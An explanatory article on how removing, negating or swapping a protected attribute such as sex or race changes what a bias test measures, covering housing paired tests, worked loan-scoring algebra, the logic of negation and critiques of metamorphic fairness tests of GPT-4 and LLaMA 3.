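# Removing, negating and swapping a protected attribute in tests for bias

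## What it means to change a protected attribute in a bias test

A protected attribute is a characteristic, such as sex, race, age, religion or disability, for which the law restricts unequal treatment or people consider it wrong. One common way to test for bias is to change that attribute in the information given to a decision-maker, such as a letting agent, a bank's scoring software or a language model, and see whether the decision changes. With a language model, this often means editing one word in the prompt, and there is more than one way to edit it.

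In the instruction "Assess a loan application from a female applicant", a tester can delete "female", negate it, or replace it with the term for another group.

| Change | Resulting instruction | What the tester finds out |
|---|---|---|
| Removal | Assess a loan application from an applicant | Does stating the attribute matter? |
| Explicit negation | Assess a loan application from an applicant who is not female | Does denying the attribute matter? |
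| Swap | Assess a loan application from a male applicant | Does the system treat two named groups alike? |

If the system returns a score, the removal gap is the score for "a female applicant" minus the score for "an applicant", and the swap gap is the score for "a female applicant" minus the score for "a male applicant". One gap can't be calculated from the other alone, because only the removal gap depends on how the system handles an applicant of unstated sex.

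### Paired tests and proxies

Fair housing groups in the United States have used the swap to investigate complaints since the 1960s, according to *Paired Testing and the Housing Discrimination Studies* (2014), an article from the US Department of Housing and Urban Development. The groups send two people with equivalent finances and backgrounds to the same landlord, for example one white and one Black, and compare what the landlord tells each of them. This is a paired test, a comparison of outputs on two inputs meant to differ only in a protected attribute.

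*Housing Discrimination Against Racial and Ethnic Minorities 2012* (Turner, Santos and colleagues, 2013) reports more than 8,000 such tests across 28 metropolitan areas. In each test, a white tester and a Black, Hispanic or Asian tester, matched on gender and age, asked about the same advertised home, and both presented themselves as clearly able to afford it. *Matched-Pair Testing in Small Business Lending Markets* describes a small pilot closer to the loan example, which the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a US regulator, ran with the Department of Justice in 2023. Black and white testers posing as well-qualified business owners made 100 visits to 50 bank branches in two counties. Lenders expressed interest in an application from 40% of the white testers and 23% of the Black testers (*CFPB Releases Study on Differential Treatment of Black and White Small Business*, on the legal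 news site Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor, 2024), a swap gap of 17 percentage points.

The testers did not state their race, so agents and loan officers had to infer it from proxies, which are features, such as a name or a postcode, that let someone guess a protected attribute. To check how well this worked, Turner and colleagues asked coders to judge each tester's race from the name and a recording of the tester's speech, and asked other coders to do it with a photograph as well. Agents were significantly more likely to refuse appointments to Black and Asian renters whose race coders could readily identify from name and speech than to minority renters whom coders took for white.

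Proxies can make a removal test miss bias. If a loan file still contains the name Maria and a degree from a women's college, a reader can easily infer the applicant's sex after "female" is deleted. The test may then find no bias because the deleted word was redundant. Proxies can also spoil a swap. If a file says "male" at the top but lists a maternity leave in the employment history, the system may react to the inconsistency.

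### Many flips and no gap

Suppose a tester runs 100 loan applications through a system twice, once with "female" and once with "male". The system approves both versions of 30 applications and refuses both versions of another 30. In 20 pairs it approves only the female version, and in the remaining 20 only the male version.

The decision changed in 40 pairs out of 100, so the flip rate, which counts changes in either direction, is 40%. But women received 30 + 20 = 50 approvals and men received 30 + 20 = 50 approvals, so the swap gap is zero. In general, if *a* is the share of pairs in which only the female version succeeds and *b* the share in which only the male version does, then

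flip rate = *a* + *b*, and signed gap = *a* − *b*.

The size of the gap can't exceed the flip rate, and the two are equal only when every flip goes the same way. A different system that flips in 10 pairs, always against the woman, has a flip rate of 10% and a gap of −10 points. It does better than the previous system on flip rate but worse on gap.

Something similar happens with real landlords. *Minority Renters Face Discrimination Housing Search*, from the National Low Income Housing Coalition, reports the rental results of Turner and colleagues. Agents told the white tester about more available units than the Black tester in 27.5% of tests, and told the Black tester about more in 18.5%. Treatment therefore differed in 46% of tests, with a net white advantage of 9 percentage points. Agents showed the white tester more units in 16.9% of tests and the Black tester more in 14.1%, so treatment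 differed in 31% of tests, with a net white advantage of under 3 points.

Turner and colleagues put more weight on the net figure. A flat may be taken between one visit and the next, or the testers may meet different agents, and such chance differences should favour each side about equally. Subtracting the minority-favoured share is meant to remove their effect. But it can remove too much, because some of the tests that favoured the minority tester may reflect a systematic preference, so they call the net figure a lower-bound estimate. *Housing Discrimination Among Available Housing Units in 2012* describes one way this could happen. Agents may steer white homeseekers away from particular units, and the two kinds of discrimination then offset each other in the net figure.

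The 40 flips in the loan example are ambiguous in the same way. They could be noise from a system that gives unstable answers, or they could come from a system that prefers women who want to open a nursery and men who want to open a garage. The second system would discriminate in 40 cases and still have no overall gap. The tester can't distinguish the two using only the flip count and the gap, and would have to run the same pairs again, see whether the same ones flip, and look for what they have in common.

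### What "not" leaves open

In a swap, the tester knows the comparator, which is the person or group whose treatment serves as the baseline. Whether the tester also knows the comparator under explicit negation depends on what negating the term logically implies.

Logicians since Aristotle have distinguished two kinds of opposites. Exactly one of two contradictories must be true, whereas two contraries cannot both be true but can both be false. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contradiction* (2006) gives "She is sitting" and "She is not sitting" as an example of contradictories. "The applicant is female" and "The applicant is not female" are also contradictories. "The applicant is young" and "The applicant is old" are contraries, since an applicant of 45 may be neither. "Old" therefore implies "not young", but not the reverse. A tester who replaces "young" with "not young" puts the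 applicant of 45 in the same class as an applicant of 80.

The problem is worse for race. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Negation* (2015), following the philosopher Peter Geach, notes that a statement can have several contraries that differ in meaning, whereas all its contradictories are true in the same circumstances. "The applicant is white" and "The applicant is Asian" are both contraries of "The applicant is Black", at least if the form allows only one answer. The contradictory, "The applicant is not Black", is compatible with either but doesn't specify which. A tester therefore can't draw any definite conclusion about white applicants from the output for "an applicant who is not Black", and has no reason to treat that output as an average over all applicants who aren't Black.

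Negating a combination of attributes is even more ambiguous. By one of De Morgan's laws, "not both young and Black" means "not young or not Black". An old Black applicant, a young white one and an old white one all fit that description, and the tester has not specified which one is meant.

Inferring "male" from "not female" requires the added premise that the applicant is either female or male. This form of inference is called a disjunctive syllogism. Speakers usually leave the "or" premise unspoken, and where the context offers only two options, as on a bank form with two boxes, denying one does amount to asserting the other. The premise is false if the applicant is nonbinary, or is a limited company, which can also apply for a loan.

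People also read more into negations than they literally mean. "Not happy" tends to convey "rather unhappy", while "not sad" usually conveys only its literal meaning, a difference the encyclopedia attributes to politeness. Similarly, people may well take "not young" as a polite way of saying "old".

Readers seem to turn a negated trait into its opposite when that opposite comes easily to mind. Mayo, Schul and Burnstein (2004), in *"I am not guilty" vs "I am innocent"*, showed students descriptions such as "Tom is not a tidy person" and timed how fast they judged whether a piece of behaviour fitted. Some traits had a ready opposite (tidy and messy), and others, such as "romantic" or "responsible", did not. When there was a ready opposite, students were faster to judge behaviour that matched the meaning of the negated description, as if they had read "not tidy" as "messy". When there was none,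 they were faster with behaviour that matched the denied trait. In a later surprise memory test, they forgot the "not" in 38% of negations without a ready opposite, remembering "not responsible" as "responsible", compared with 14% of negations with one.

If this result also holds for demographic terms, readers would mostly understand "not female" as "male", while "not Black" would keep them thinking of Blackness. This is an extrapolation, since the experiment tested character traits in Hebrew with human readers.

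### Why "not female" sounds odd

"Not female" and "male" can suggest different things even when they describe the same applicants. The linguist Laurence Horn proposed that when two expressions could both apply, speakers use the shorter, more usual one for typical situations and the longer one for unusual ones. For example, "She got the machine to stop" suggests that she did not simply press the button. This is an implicature, which is something a speaker conveys without stating it. Similarly, a reader who sees "an applicant who is not female" may wonder why the writer avoided "male". Perhaps the applicant is nonbinary, or perhaps the loan scheme is meant for women.

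This tendency is not very dependable. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Implicature* reports the philosopher Wayne Davis's objection that "adult female horse" is longer than "mare" but often carries no extra suggestion. The case for "not female" is stronger because the phrase also contains a negation, and people typically use negation to deny something that somebody has already considered. "My wife is not pregnant" is a strange remark unless someone was already wondering whether she was.

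Psychologists have measured a version of this effect with stereotypes. In *The Negation Bias in Stereotype Maintenance*, Beukeboom, Burgers and colleagues (2019) asked 693 speakers of English, Dutch, Hungarian, Finnish and Serbian to rate descriptions of people's behaviour. In all five languages, participants found negated descriptions more fitting for behaviour that went against a stereotype. For example, "He is not stupid" suits a garbage man with a high IQ score better than a professor with one. In one of the earlier Dutch experiments in *The Negation Bias*, by Beukeboom, Finkenauer and Wigboldus, people who read a negated description inferred that the trait was unexpected in that person.

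So "not female" may convey an expectation of a woman as well as the denial. None of these experiments involved a language model, but models learn from text that people wrote, so some of the pattern probably carries over.

### Three assumptions behind treating the changes as equivalent

Tests of language models often treat removing, negating and swapping a protected attribute as if they were variants of one check. *Efficient Fairness Testing in Large Language Models* (2025), for example, groups "negation / substitution" together in a list of eleven ways to alter a prompt. The three edits are interchangeable only if leaving the attribute out is neutral, negating it picks out a single comparison group, and nothing else changes along with the word.

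*Metamorphic Testing for Fairness Evaluation in Large Language Models* (2025) includes a test that deletes "young African-American" from a request to evaluate "a young African-American candidate" for a managerial position. The response should keep the same sentiment and tone, so the test treats the plain "candidate" as the unbiased case. But a reader may assume a race when none is mentioned, and a system may also respond to any mention of race, whichever race it is.

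A disagreement at a National Academies workshop on housing tests shows why the choice between swapping and removing a protected attribute matters. Some participants wanted to know how Black homeseekers would fare if they were white, and white homeseekers if they were Black. Others wanted to know how either group would fare if there were no racial discrimination. Swapping race addresses the first question. Removing it seems to address the second, but would do so only if leaving race unstated were neutral.

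When a form offers only two options for sex, negating one plausibly picks out a single comparator. Negating a race does not, because several others remain, and neither does negating "young" or "old" once middle-aged people are included.

Researchers who use paired testing have always had trouble keeping everything else the same. They cannot assign race to a tester at random, and testers usually know what the study is for, so their expectations of discrimination can affect how they behave. Editing a prompt has the advantage that no one has to play the applicant, but it leaves open whether the rest of the file should change when the applicant's sex does, a question that causal definitions of counterfactual fairness are meant to make precise. It also introduces differences in wording. The negated loan instruction is three words longer than the original and much clumsier. If the output changes,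 the tester cannot tell whether the negation or the clumsy wording caused the change without a paraphrase baseline, which measures how much the output changes when the tester rewords the instruction but leaves the applicant female.

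## A loan scorer that passes one test and fails another

Suppose a bank uses software that reads a loan application and returns a score, which estimates the probability that the applicant will repay. Let *s*(female) be the score when the application says the applicant is female, *s*(male) the score when it says male, and *s*(0) the score when it leaves sex out. The rest of the application stays the same.

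With *R* for the removal gap,

*R*(female) = *s*(female) − *s*(0) and *R*(male) = *s*(male) − *s*(0).

Subtracting the second equation from the first cancels *s*(0) and leaves the swap gap:

*R*(female) − *R*(male) = *s*(female) − *s*(male).

A tester can therefore calculate the swap gap from the two removal gaps, but can't calculate the removal gaps from the swap gap alone. If *s*(0) rises by 0.10, both removal gaps fall by 0.10 and the swap gap doesn't change.

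The table gives the scores of three invented scorers for the same application.

| Scorer | Sex left out | Male | Female | Removal gap, male | Removal gap, female | Swap gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Penalises any mention of sex | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.50 | −0.10 | −0.10 | 0 |
| Shifts slightly up for men, down for women | 0.60 | 0.64 | 0.56 | +0.04 | −0.04 | −0.08 |
| Fills in the missing sex, usually as male | 0.68 | 0.70 | 0.50 | +0.02 | −0.18 | −0.20 |

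### A penalty for any mention of sex

The scorer that penalises any mention of sex passes every swap test, because an application gets 0.50 whether it says the applicant is a man or a woman. It fails a removal test, because the same application gets 0.60 when it doesn't mention sex. This is a mention effect, a change in output caused by stating the attribute, whatever its value.

If every application states the applicant's sex, everyone gets the same penalty. But if loan officers write "female applicant" for women and just "applicant" for men, women get 0.50 and men get 0.60. The scorer then produces a gap of 0.10 between the sexes even though it has no swap gap.

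An audit that only swaps the attribute can't detect this, because every version of the file carries some value of it. Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, gave five language models hiring, lending and medical triage files that differed only in the applicant's name. None of their 36 planned comparisons showed a demographic difference after they corrected for the number of comparisons. But every file had a name on it, so a shift common to all names would have cancelled out.

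A swap test also can't show which of the two versions accounts for a gap. In *Hidden in the Reasons*, Agarwal, Wilson and colleagues (2026) took 8,373 real mortgage applications from areas with large minority populations and gave four small open-weight models two versions of each, with identical applicant finances. One version kept the applicant's own neighbourhood, and the other substituted a mostly white neighbourhood of similar income in the same metropolitan area. The applications never stated race, so the swap changed a proxy for it. For applications from Hispanic neighbourhoods in New York, Llama-3.1-8B denied 54.7% of the original versions and 34.0% of the altered ones. Both versions included neighbourhood figures, so the result doesn't show whether the Hispanic neighbourhood raised the denial rate or the white one lowered it.

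The result can also depend on which output the tester compares. Another of the models, Mistral-7B, would pass a swap test that compares decisions but fail one that compares the reasons given for denials. It denied the two versions at almost the same rate, but when it denied both, it tended to list more reasons for the version from the minority neighbourhood.

### Two passes that add up to a failure

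Few systems return exactly the same score twice, so testers usually allow a tolerance, *e*, and pass any gap no larger than that. Suppose both removal gaps pass. Each then lies between −*e* and +*e*, and the swap gap is the difference between them. That difference is largest when one removal gap is at +*e* and the other at −*e*, so the most the tester can conclude is that

|*s*(female) − *s*(male)| ≤ 2*e*.

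The loan scorer shifts scores up by 0.04 for men and down by 0.04 for women. With a tolerance of 0.05, it passes when either "male" or "female" is removed, but fails when one is swapped for the other, because the score then changes by 0.08. To guarantee a swap gap of at most 0.05, a tester has to run the removal tests with a tolerance of 0.025. Adding more groups doesn't loosen the bound, since it applies to each pair separately.

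Scores that differ by less than the tolerance can also lead to different decisions. If the bank approves applications at 0.60 or above, it approves the man at 0.64 and the applicant whose sex it doesn't know, but refuses the woman at 0.56.

Published bias metrics divide along similar lines. Czarnowska, Vyas and Shah (2021), in *Quantifying Social Biases in NLP*, reviewed 146 papers on bias in language software and fitted 22 metrics into a common scheme. Some metrics compare groups with each other, as a swap does. Others compare each group with a "background", which may be the sentence before the tester edits it, the whole test set, or everyone outside the group. When the unedited sentence leaves the attribute out, comparing against it amounts to measuring a removal gap. Czarnowska and colleagues argue that the right choice depends on the researcher's question.

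The choice between removing and swapping the attribute can reverse a ranking of systems. Many of these metrics use absolute differences, which discard the sign. On that measure, the scorer that penalises any mention of sex has an average removal gap of 0.10, so it looks worse than the one that shifts men up and women down, which has a gap of 0.04. The ranking reverses under swapping, where their gaps are 0 and 0.08. Keeping the signs would avoid some of the confusion, because the removal gaps would be −0.10 for both men and women with the first scorer, but +0.04 for men and −0.04 for women with the second.

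The tolerance needs a justification, and the test has to be precise enough to detect differences of that size. In follow-up tests, Vohra and Ravikiran set their tolerance at the size of the disparities reported in an earlier study of charitable aid, which was 0.067 positions for rankings of applicants. In lending they could only detect differences of about 0.132 positions or more, so they could neither find nor rule out a gap of 0.067.

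### Filling in the missing sex

Imagine 1,000 applicants whose files are identical once sex is left out. Of these, 900 are men, 70% of whom repay, and 100 are women, 50% of whom repay. That makes 630 + 50 = 680 repayments, so the correct score for a file that omits sex is 0.68. In general, if *q* is the probability that the applicant is male,

*s*(0) = *q* *s*(male) + (1 − *q*) *s*(female).

With the applicant's sex deleted, the score is 0.9 × 0.70 + 0.1 × 0.50 = 0.68. Deleting "male" therefore lowers the score by only 0.02, while deleting "female" raises it by 0.18. A tester who tried deleting only "male" would pass the scorer, even though swapping "male" and "female" changes the score by 0.20.

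Substituting the formula into the definitions of the removal gaps shows where the imbalance comes from:

*R*(male) = (1 − *q*) × [*s*(male) − *s*(female)]

*R*(female) = −*q* × [*s*(male) − *s*(female)].

Each removal gap is the difference between men's and women's scores multiplied by the probability of the other sex. Removal is therefore a weak test for the sex with the higher probability. With *q* at 0.9 and a tolerance of 0.05, the scorer would pass when "male" is deleted unless the swap gap exceeded 0.50.

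Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Explaining by Removing*, studied this kind of averaging as a way to explain what a model's predictions depend on. They proved that, given a model's full predictions and a distribution for the data, it is the only way to remove a feature that is consistent with the laws of probability. The score for the shortened file must be the average of the scores for the complete files, weighted by how likely each missing value is given everything else. Filling in a single default value is the extreme case, where that value gets all the weight. If a scorer treats every unlabelled applicant as a man, *q* is 1, so deleting "male" doesn't change the score and deleting "female" has the same effect as swapping it for "male". Language models may have such defaults. *Unmasking Implicit Bias* (2025) reports that when no demographics are stated, their answers most resemble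 those for middle-aged, abled, native-born and Caucasian personas.

The loan scorer's weights change with the rest of the applicant's file. In *A Discussion of Discrimination and Fairness in Insurance Pricing*, Lindholm, Richman and colleagues (2022) derive the same formula for an insurer that drops a protected attribute from its pricing. The price becomes an average of the group-specific prices, weighted by the probability of each group given the customer's other details. They call this proxy discrimination because the insurer still uses the attribute by implicitly inferring it from those details.

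For the applicant named Maria with a degree from a women's college, *q* might be 0.05. If the scores with sex stated are still 0.70 for "male" and 0.50 for "female", the score without it is 0.05 × 0.70 + 0.95 × 0.50 = 0.51. Deleting "female" moves the score by only 0.01, so the scorer easily passes the deletion test, though changing "female" to "male" would still move the score by 0.20.

An insurer or a bank could choose other weights. *Discrimination-free Insurance Pricing with Privatized Sensitive Attributes* (2025) describes a price that averages over the groups with fixed weights, typically each group's share of all customers. If 60% of the bank's applicants are men, this method gives a score of 0.62 with or without the women's college in the file. The group-specific scores haven't changed, but the removal gap for "female" has grown from −0.01 to −0.12 only because the bank handles missing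 information differently.

If sex doesn't help predict repayment once the rest of the file is known, the weights don't matter. An applicant then gets the same score whether listed as a man, a woman or of unstated sex, so the scorer passes both tests. Lindholm and colleagues construct an insurance example of this kind in which average prices still differ between groups, because the groups differ in legitimate risk factors.

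### When the missing word is itself informative

The averaging formula requires that the scorer's scores be consistent probabilities and that the presence or absence of the word carry no information of its own.

Real applicants may leave a box blank for a reason. If women do so more often than men, perhaps because they expect discrimination, men might make up 60% of the blank files instead of 90%. The correct score for a blank file is then 0.62 instead of 0.68, which is still an average of the men's and women's scores but with different weights. *When Pattern-by-Pattern Works* (2025) derives the general form of this average, weighting the score for each possible missing value by that value's probability among files with the same entries missing. The derivation assumes that, once all the values are known, the outcome doesn't depend on which ones were missing. *Sharing pattern submodels for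 prediction with missing values* (2022) also notes that the best prediction may depend on which entries are blank even when the outcome does not.

If people who skip boxes repay less often, that assumption is false. The correct score for a blank file could be 0.45, lower than the score for either sex. So a mention effect isn't necessarily a mistake about repayment, although the bank might still have good reason not to want one. In a bias test, the tester deletes the word, so its absence isn't evidence about the applicant. But the scorer can't distinguish that deletion from an applicant's choice to leave the box blank.

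A simple check can rule out pure averaging, because an average can't fall outside the range of the scores that go into it. A score of 0.60 with sex left out can't be an average of 0.50 and 0.50, so the scorer that penalises any mention of sex must be doing something else. A scorer that passes the check may still not be purely averaging. The scores 0.64, 0.56 and 0.60 fit averaging with *q* at 0.5, but they fit equally well with a scorer that assumes the applicant is a man with probability 0.9, which would give 0.632 by averaging, and then subtracts 0.032 when the file doesn't mention sex. The three scores alone aren't enough to separate the effect of a default group from the effect of mentioning sex.

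### Why a language model need not average

A conventional scorer can learn to average its predictions over the possible values of a missing entry. Covert and colleagues show that a model trained on files with some entries blanked out will do this if training succeeds perfectly and the choice of blanks is independent of the data. The second condition is unlikely to hold for language models, because they learn mostly from text in which people mention someone's sex or race for a reason. Ordinary training also doesn't require a model's answers to separate prompts to be consistent with each other.

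In *Latent Coherence*, Potash (2026) tested whether the probability estimates of seven recent models fit together. One item asked whether a textile plant would close, given conflicting reports from several sources, one of which might be careful or careless. In separate prompts, the model estimated the probability of closure, the probability that this source was careful, and the probability of closure in each case, careful or careless. The correct answers satisfy the same formula as the loan scores: 0.258 × 0.114 + 0.742 × 0.374 = 0.307.

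GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 missed the average implied by their own answers by only 1.5 and 1.9 percentage points. Other models did much worse on harder items that described the probabilities in words. On the hardest group, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Claude Haiku 5.5 had average discrepancies equivalent to roughly 15 and 19 percentage points for a probability near 50%. A loan application rarely gives the probability that the applicant is a man, so it is probably closer to these items than to the ones that gave every number.

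Potash also asked some questions in three wordings, much as in a paraphrase baseline. GLM 5.3's discrepancies mostly changed with the wording, which suggests unstable answers, while some of Gemini's persisted. The persistent errors varied from item to item, so no fixed correction would remove them. None of the items involved demographic attributes, and a model asked for a loan score may not treat it as a probability. The results make it plausible that the better models average approximately, but a tester would have to check this for the scorer being tested.

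When information is missing, a model may also settle on one value instead of spreading its answer over several. Van Buuren (2026), in *LLMs as Implicit Imputers*, asked gpt-4o-mini, an older OpenAI model, 400 questions with and without the paragraph that contained the answer, ten times each way. In 41 cases the model was right with the paragraph and gave the same wrong answer every time without it. For example, it took "AFC" in a question about American football to mean the Asian Football Confederation. In 175 cases its answers varied without the paragraph. If a model settles on one sex for some files where sex is missing and spreads its answer over both for others, no single value of *q* will describe it.

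### Who counts as "not B"

Explicit negation brings in the same weights. Suppose a scorer gives applicants from four ethnic groups these scores: A 0.70, B 0.50, C 0.50 and D 0.80. The groups make up 60%, 15%, 20% and 5% of applicants. A scorer that averages consistently will treat "not B" as a mixture of A, C and D in proportion to their shares:

*s*(not B) = (0.60 × 0.70 + 0.20 × 0.50 + 0.05 × 0.80) / 0.85 = 0.659.

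Dividing by 0.85 rescales the three shares so that they add up to 1. Group B's score is 0.159 below this average.

If A and C exchange shares, so that A makes up 20% of applicants and C 60%, the average for "not B" falls to 0.565 and B's shortfall shrinks to 0.065. With a tolerance of 0.10, the scorer fails in the first population and passes in the second, although it gives every group the same score in both.

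Groups with equal scores can also get different results. In the second population, B and C both score 0.50, but "not C" averages 0.638, so C falls short by 0.138, more than twice B's shortfall. C is so large that its low score pulls down the average for "not B", while the average for "not C" excludes C.

Removal has the same weakness. The score with ethnicity left out is an average over all four groups, B included, and a little algebra gives

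*R*(B) = (1 − B's share) × [*s*(B) − *s*(not B)].

The removal gap for B is −0.135 in the first population and −0.055 in the second. The swap gaps don't change. In both populations, B scores 0.20 less than A, the same as C, and 0.30 less than D.

Public health statisticians have run into this problem when comparing states. *Methodological Issues in Measuring Health Disparities* (Keppel, Pamuk and colleagues, 2005) covers the percentage of mothers who received no prenatal care in the first three months of pregnancy, and measures how far the rates for different racial and ethnic groups were, on average, from a reference point. Mississippi had the larger disparity when the reference was the best-off group's rate (10.8 points, against 8.0 in Maine), but Maine had the larger one when the reference was each state's overall rate (7.7 points, against 5.7 in Mississippi). Non-Hispanic white women,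 the best-off group in both states, accounted for 95% of births in Maine and 53% in Mississippi, so Maine's overall rate was close to theirs and Mississippi's was not. Keppel and colleagues recommend that researchers always name their reference point and explain why they chose it.

The US government's Healthy People 2030 programme avoids the overall rate for this reason. *Measuring Progress Toward Target Attainment and the Elimination of Health Disparities* (Huang, Uribe and Talih, 2024) explains that the programme compares each group with the best-off one, and also compares the best-off group with an unweighted average of the others. In the loan example, B's rate would be 0.30 below D's, and the average of A, B and C would be 0.233 below D's, whatever each group's share of the applicants. The drawback is that the best-off group may be small, as D is with only 5% of the applicants, which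 makes its rate less reliable.

A health statistician knows the population shares, but a tester who writes "not B" in a prompt usually doesn't know what weights a language model gives the remaining groups, or whether it averages over them at all. A new version of the model could change the gap by changing those weights, without changing its scores for A, B, C or D. Testing B against A, C and D separately takes three swaps and doesn't depend on the weights.

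## Tests of GPT-4 and LLaMA 3 that use "negation" in several senses

Testers can't check a chatbot's evaluation of an employee the way a bank can check its loan scores against later repayments, because the evaluation is several paragraphs of prose and many different answers would be acceptable. Software engineers call this the oracle problem, where an oracle is anything that tells a tester whether an output is correct.

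Metamorphic testing works around the problem by comparing a program's outputs with each other. In *From Untestable to Testable*, Terragni (2026) traces the method to a 1998 report by T. Y. Chen, S. C. Cheung and S. M. Yiu, and illustrates it with squaring. A tester may not know the square of 7,919, but does know that −7,919 has the same square. If a program returns different squares for the two numbers, at least one is wrong, even if the tester can't tell which.

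Testers call the rule that links the outputs a metamorphic relation. With *f* for the program, the relation for squaring is

if *x*₂ = −*x*₁, then *f*(*x*₂) = *f*(*x*₁).

A bias test can take the same form. The tester changes a demographic term instead of a minus sign and expects some aspect of the reply, such as how positive it sounds, to stay the same.

The method depends on the relation being what *Bidirectional Empowerment of Metamorphic Testing and Large Language Models* (Zheng, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) calls a necessary property, one that every correct system satisfies. Arithmetic guarantees this for squaring, but nothing comparable guarantees that a fair chatbot always keeps the same tone. *Fairness Testing* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) defines a "fairness bug" as a mismatch between how software behaves and the fairness conditions it has to meet, and those conditions depend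 on which definition of fairness its developers adopt. A tester therefore has to justify the expected equality before counting a violation as a bug.

### What the relations change

In each of three papers from 2025, Madhusudan Srinivasan, a computer scientist at East Carolina University, and several co-authors used metamorphic testing to look for bias in OpenAI's GPT-4 and Meta's LLaMA 3. Newer models have superseded both, so the fault counts are now mainly useful for understanding the tests.

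*Metamorphic Testing for Fairness Evaluation in Large Language Models* sets out 17 relations. Some add, remove or change demographic terms, while others only reword or reorder the prompt. Under all of them, the reply should keep the same sentiment (positive or negative) and tone (an emotion such as happy, sad, angry, fearful or surprised). Small language models trained to classify text label both. *Efficient Fairness Testing in Large Language Models* has 11 relations, largely the same ones, and compares only sentiment. *GenFair* (Srinivasan and Abdel, 2025) adds a step that generates more varied prompts, and compares tone.

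The table shows some of the edits, under the authors' own labels.

| Authors' label | Before | After | What changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removal | a female software engineer | a software engineer | Sex is no longer stated |
| Selective negation | a male applicant | a female applicant | Swap of sex |
| Selective negation | a lawyer | an artist | Swap of occupation |
| Total negation | a young Asian employee | an old Hispanic employee | Swap of age and ethnicity |
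| Substitution | a young, male nurse | a young, female nurse | Swap of sex |
| Negation (*GenFair*'s prompt generator) | female | not female | Explicit negation of sex |
| Counterfactual (*GenFair*) | a nurse is recognized | a nurse is not recognized | Negation of the event |

Most of these "negations" are swaps. Selective negation and substitution make the same edit, turning "male" into "female", and differ only in the surrounding sentence. *Efficient Fairness Testing in Large Language Models* also lists substitution twice, with the same definition and example. Three of its 11 relations therefore swap a single attribute, so faults found by all three are not three independent pieces of evidence.

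*GenFair* uses "negation" in two senses. Its prompt-generation step negates "female" as "not female", but its negation relations change a male applicant into a female one and a young Asian employee into an old Hispanic one. The results for the negation relations therefore don't show how the models respond to "not female".

"Hispanic" isn't the opposite of "Asian" in any sense. The papers' list of ethnicities has five entries (Caucasian, African-American, Asian, Hispanic and Native American), so "not Asian" could mean any of the other four, and Hispanic is the tester's choice. Someone can also be both, such as a Peruvian of Japanese descent.

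Total negation has a further drawback for papers that set out to find intersectional bias, which is bias against a combination of attributes. Suppose a model rates employees as follows (the numbers are invented):

| | Asian | Hispanic |
|---|---|---|
| Young | 0.70 | 0.50 |
| Old | 0.50 | 0.70 |

Going from a young Asian employee to an old Hispanic one leaves the rating at 0.70, so the model passes. Changing only the age or only the ethnicity would lower it by 0.20. To measure the intersectional effect, a tester needs all four ratings:

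[*s*(young Asian) − *s*(old Asian)] − [*s*(young Hispanic) − *s*(old Hispanic)] = 0.20 − (−0.20) = 0.40.

This is how much the effect of age differs between the two ethnicities. If total negation changes the reply, the tester can't tell whether age, ethnicity or the combination caused the change.

The "counterfactual" relation keeps the nurse's attributes the same and negates what happened to the nurse. A good reply about someone whose work went unrecognised may well sound more sympathetic or disappointed than one about an award winner, so the two replies shouldn't have to match in tone.

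Outside fairness research, testers normally expect a negation to change the output. For example, adding "not" to a news story should change a fake-news detector's verdict. In *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing*, Cho, Ruberto and Terragni (2025) collected 191 relations from 44 papers, leaving out papers that tested only for fairness or bias. When they added negations to inputs for GPT-4 and two other models, the output failed to change as expected in 27% of tests. The fairness papers also use the word "negation" but expect the output to stay the same, which makes sense when the sex in a loan application is swapped but not when an event is negated.

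### Rewording produces faults too

*Metamorphic Testing for Fairness Evaluation in Large Language Models* builds 4,700 test cases by filling 12 question templates with two to four attributes at a time, such as a religion, an occupation and a marital status. On GPT-4, removing every attribute produced about 2,200 tone faults, the most of any relation. The paper attributes this to the model having to rely on the rest of the prompt, which exposes any bias tied to the demographic details.

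The paper's other results make this hard to accept. Three of the relations only paraphrase, yet each produced around 2,000 tone faults, about as many as the substitutions did. In one example, "a veteran engineer with 20 years of aerospace experience" becomes an engineer with "two decades" of it. The paraphrase drops the word "veteran" but hardly changes who the engineer is, and neither version mentions sex, race or religion.

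If every relation ran on all 4,700 cases, total removal changed the tone in about 47% of them and paraphrasing in about 43%. Most of the 2,200 faults after total removal would therefore probably have occurred after almost any edit. Calling every fault a bias would imply that GPT-4 discriminates nearly as much between two wordings of a question as between a question with demographic details and one without. The other 200 or so faults may be due to the missing attributes, although removing them also changes the wording more than a light paraphrase does. Separating the effect of the missing attributes from that of the rewording requires a statistical comparison with a paraphrase baseline.

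The relation that produced the most tone faults in LLaMA 3 only reorders demographic details. In the paper's example, "John, a 30-year-old African American software engineer" becomes an African American software engineer who is 30 years old. Every relation produced roughly 1,500 to 2,500 tone faults in LLaMA 3, which again suggests a large background level of change in tone.

Some of the background variation in tone may be random. The paper reports a temperature of 0.7, a setting that controls how much the models' replies vary between runs, but it also says the replies came from deterministic decoding, which would mean no deliberate randomness. The researchers collected only one reply per prompt, so the results can't show how often the tone would have changed if they had asked the same question again.

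Zheng and colleagues warn that a violation may reflect ordinary random variation and recommend repeated runs. Cho and colleagues took about 99,000 tests that had failed once and ran each nine more times. Only 28% failed all ten times, though 62% failed at least six. A single failure is therefore some evidence of a persistent problem, but far from conclusive.

The number of possible labels also affects the number of faults. Tone has more categories than sentiment, so small, harmless differences between replies have more chances to count as faults. If a classifier assigned labels at random, two replies would get different labels half the time with two equally likely categories and 80% of the time with five. Real classifiers do much better than that, but extra categories still tend to add faults. GPT-4's sentiment faults numbered only 300 to 600 per relation, and the paper concludes that tone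 is more sensitive to unfairness, which Zheng and colleagues repeat in their survey, but tone's extra categories could explain some of the difference.

*Efficient Fairness Testing in Large Language Models* provides better evidence for a demographic effect. It used 500 prompts written by GPT-4 to find the best order in which to run the relations. On GPT-4, the fault rate starts at 0.26 when total negation is run first and at 0.02 when a paraphrasing relation is run first. Paraphrasing seems to have changed the sentiment very rarely in this set-up, so randomness and clumsy phrasing can't account for most of the 0.26.

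A rate of 0.26 still isn't a measure of bias. One prompt is about the challenges an "elderly teacher" might face with new educational technologies. Making the teacher young changes the question, so a good answer could reasonably become more positive.

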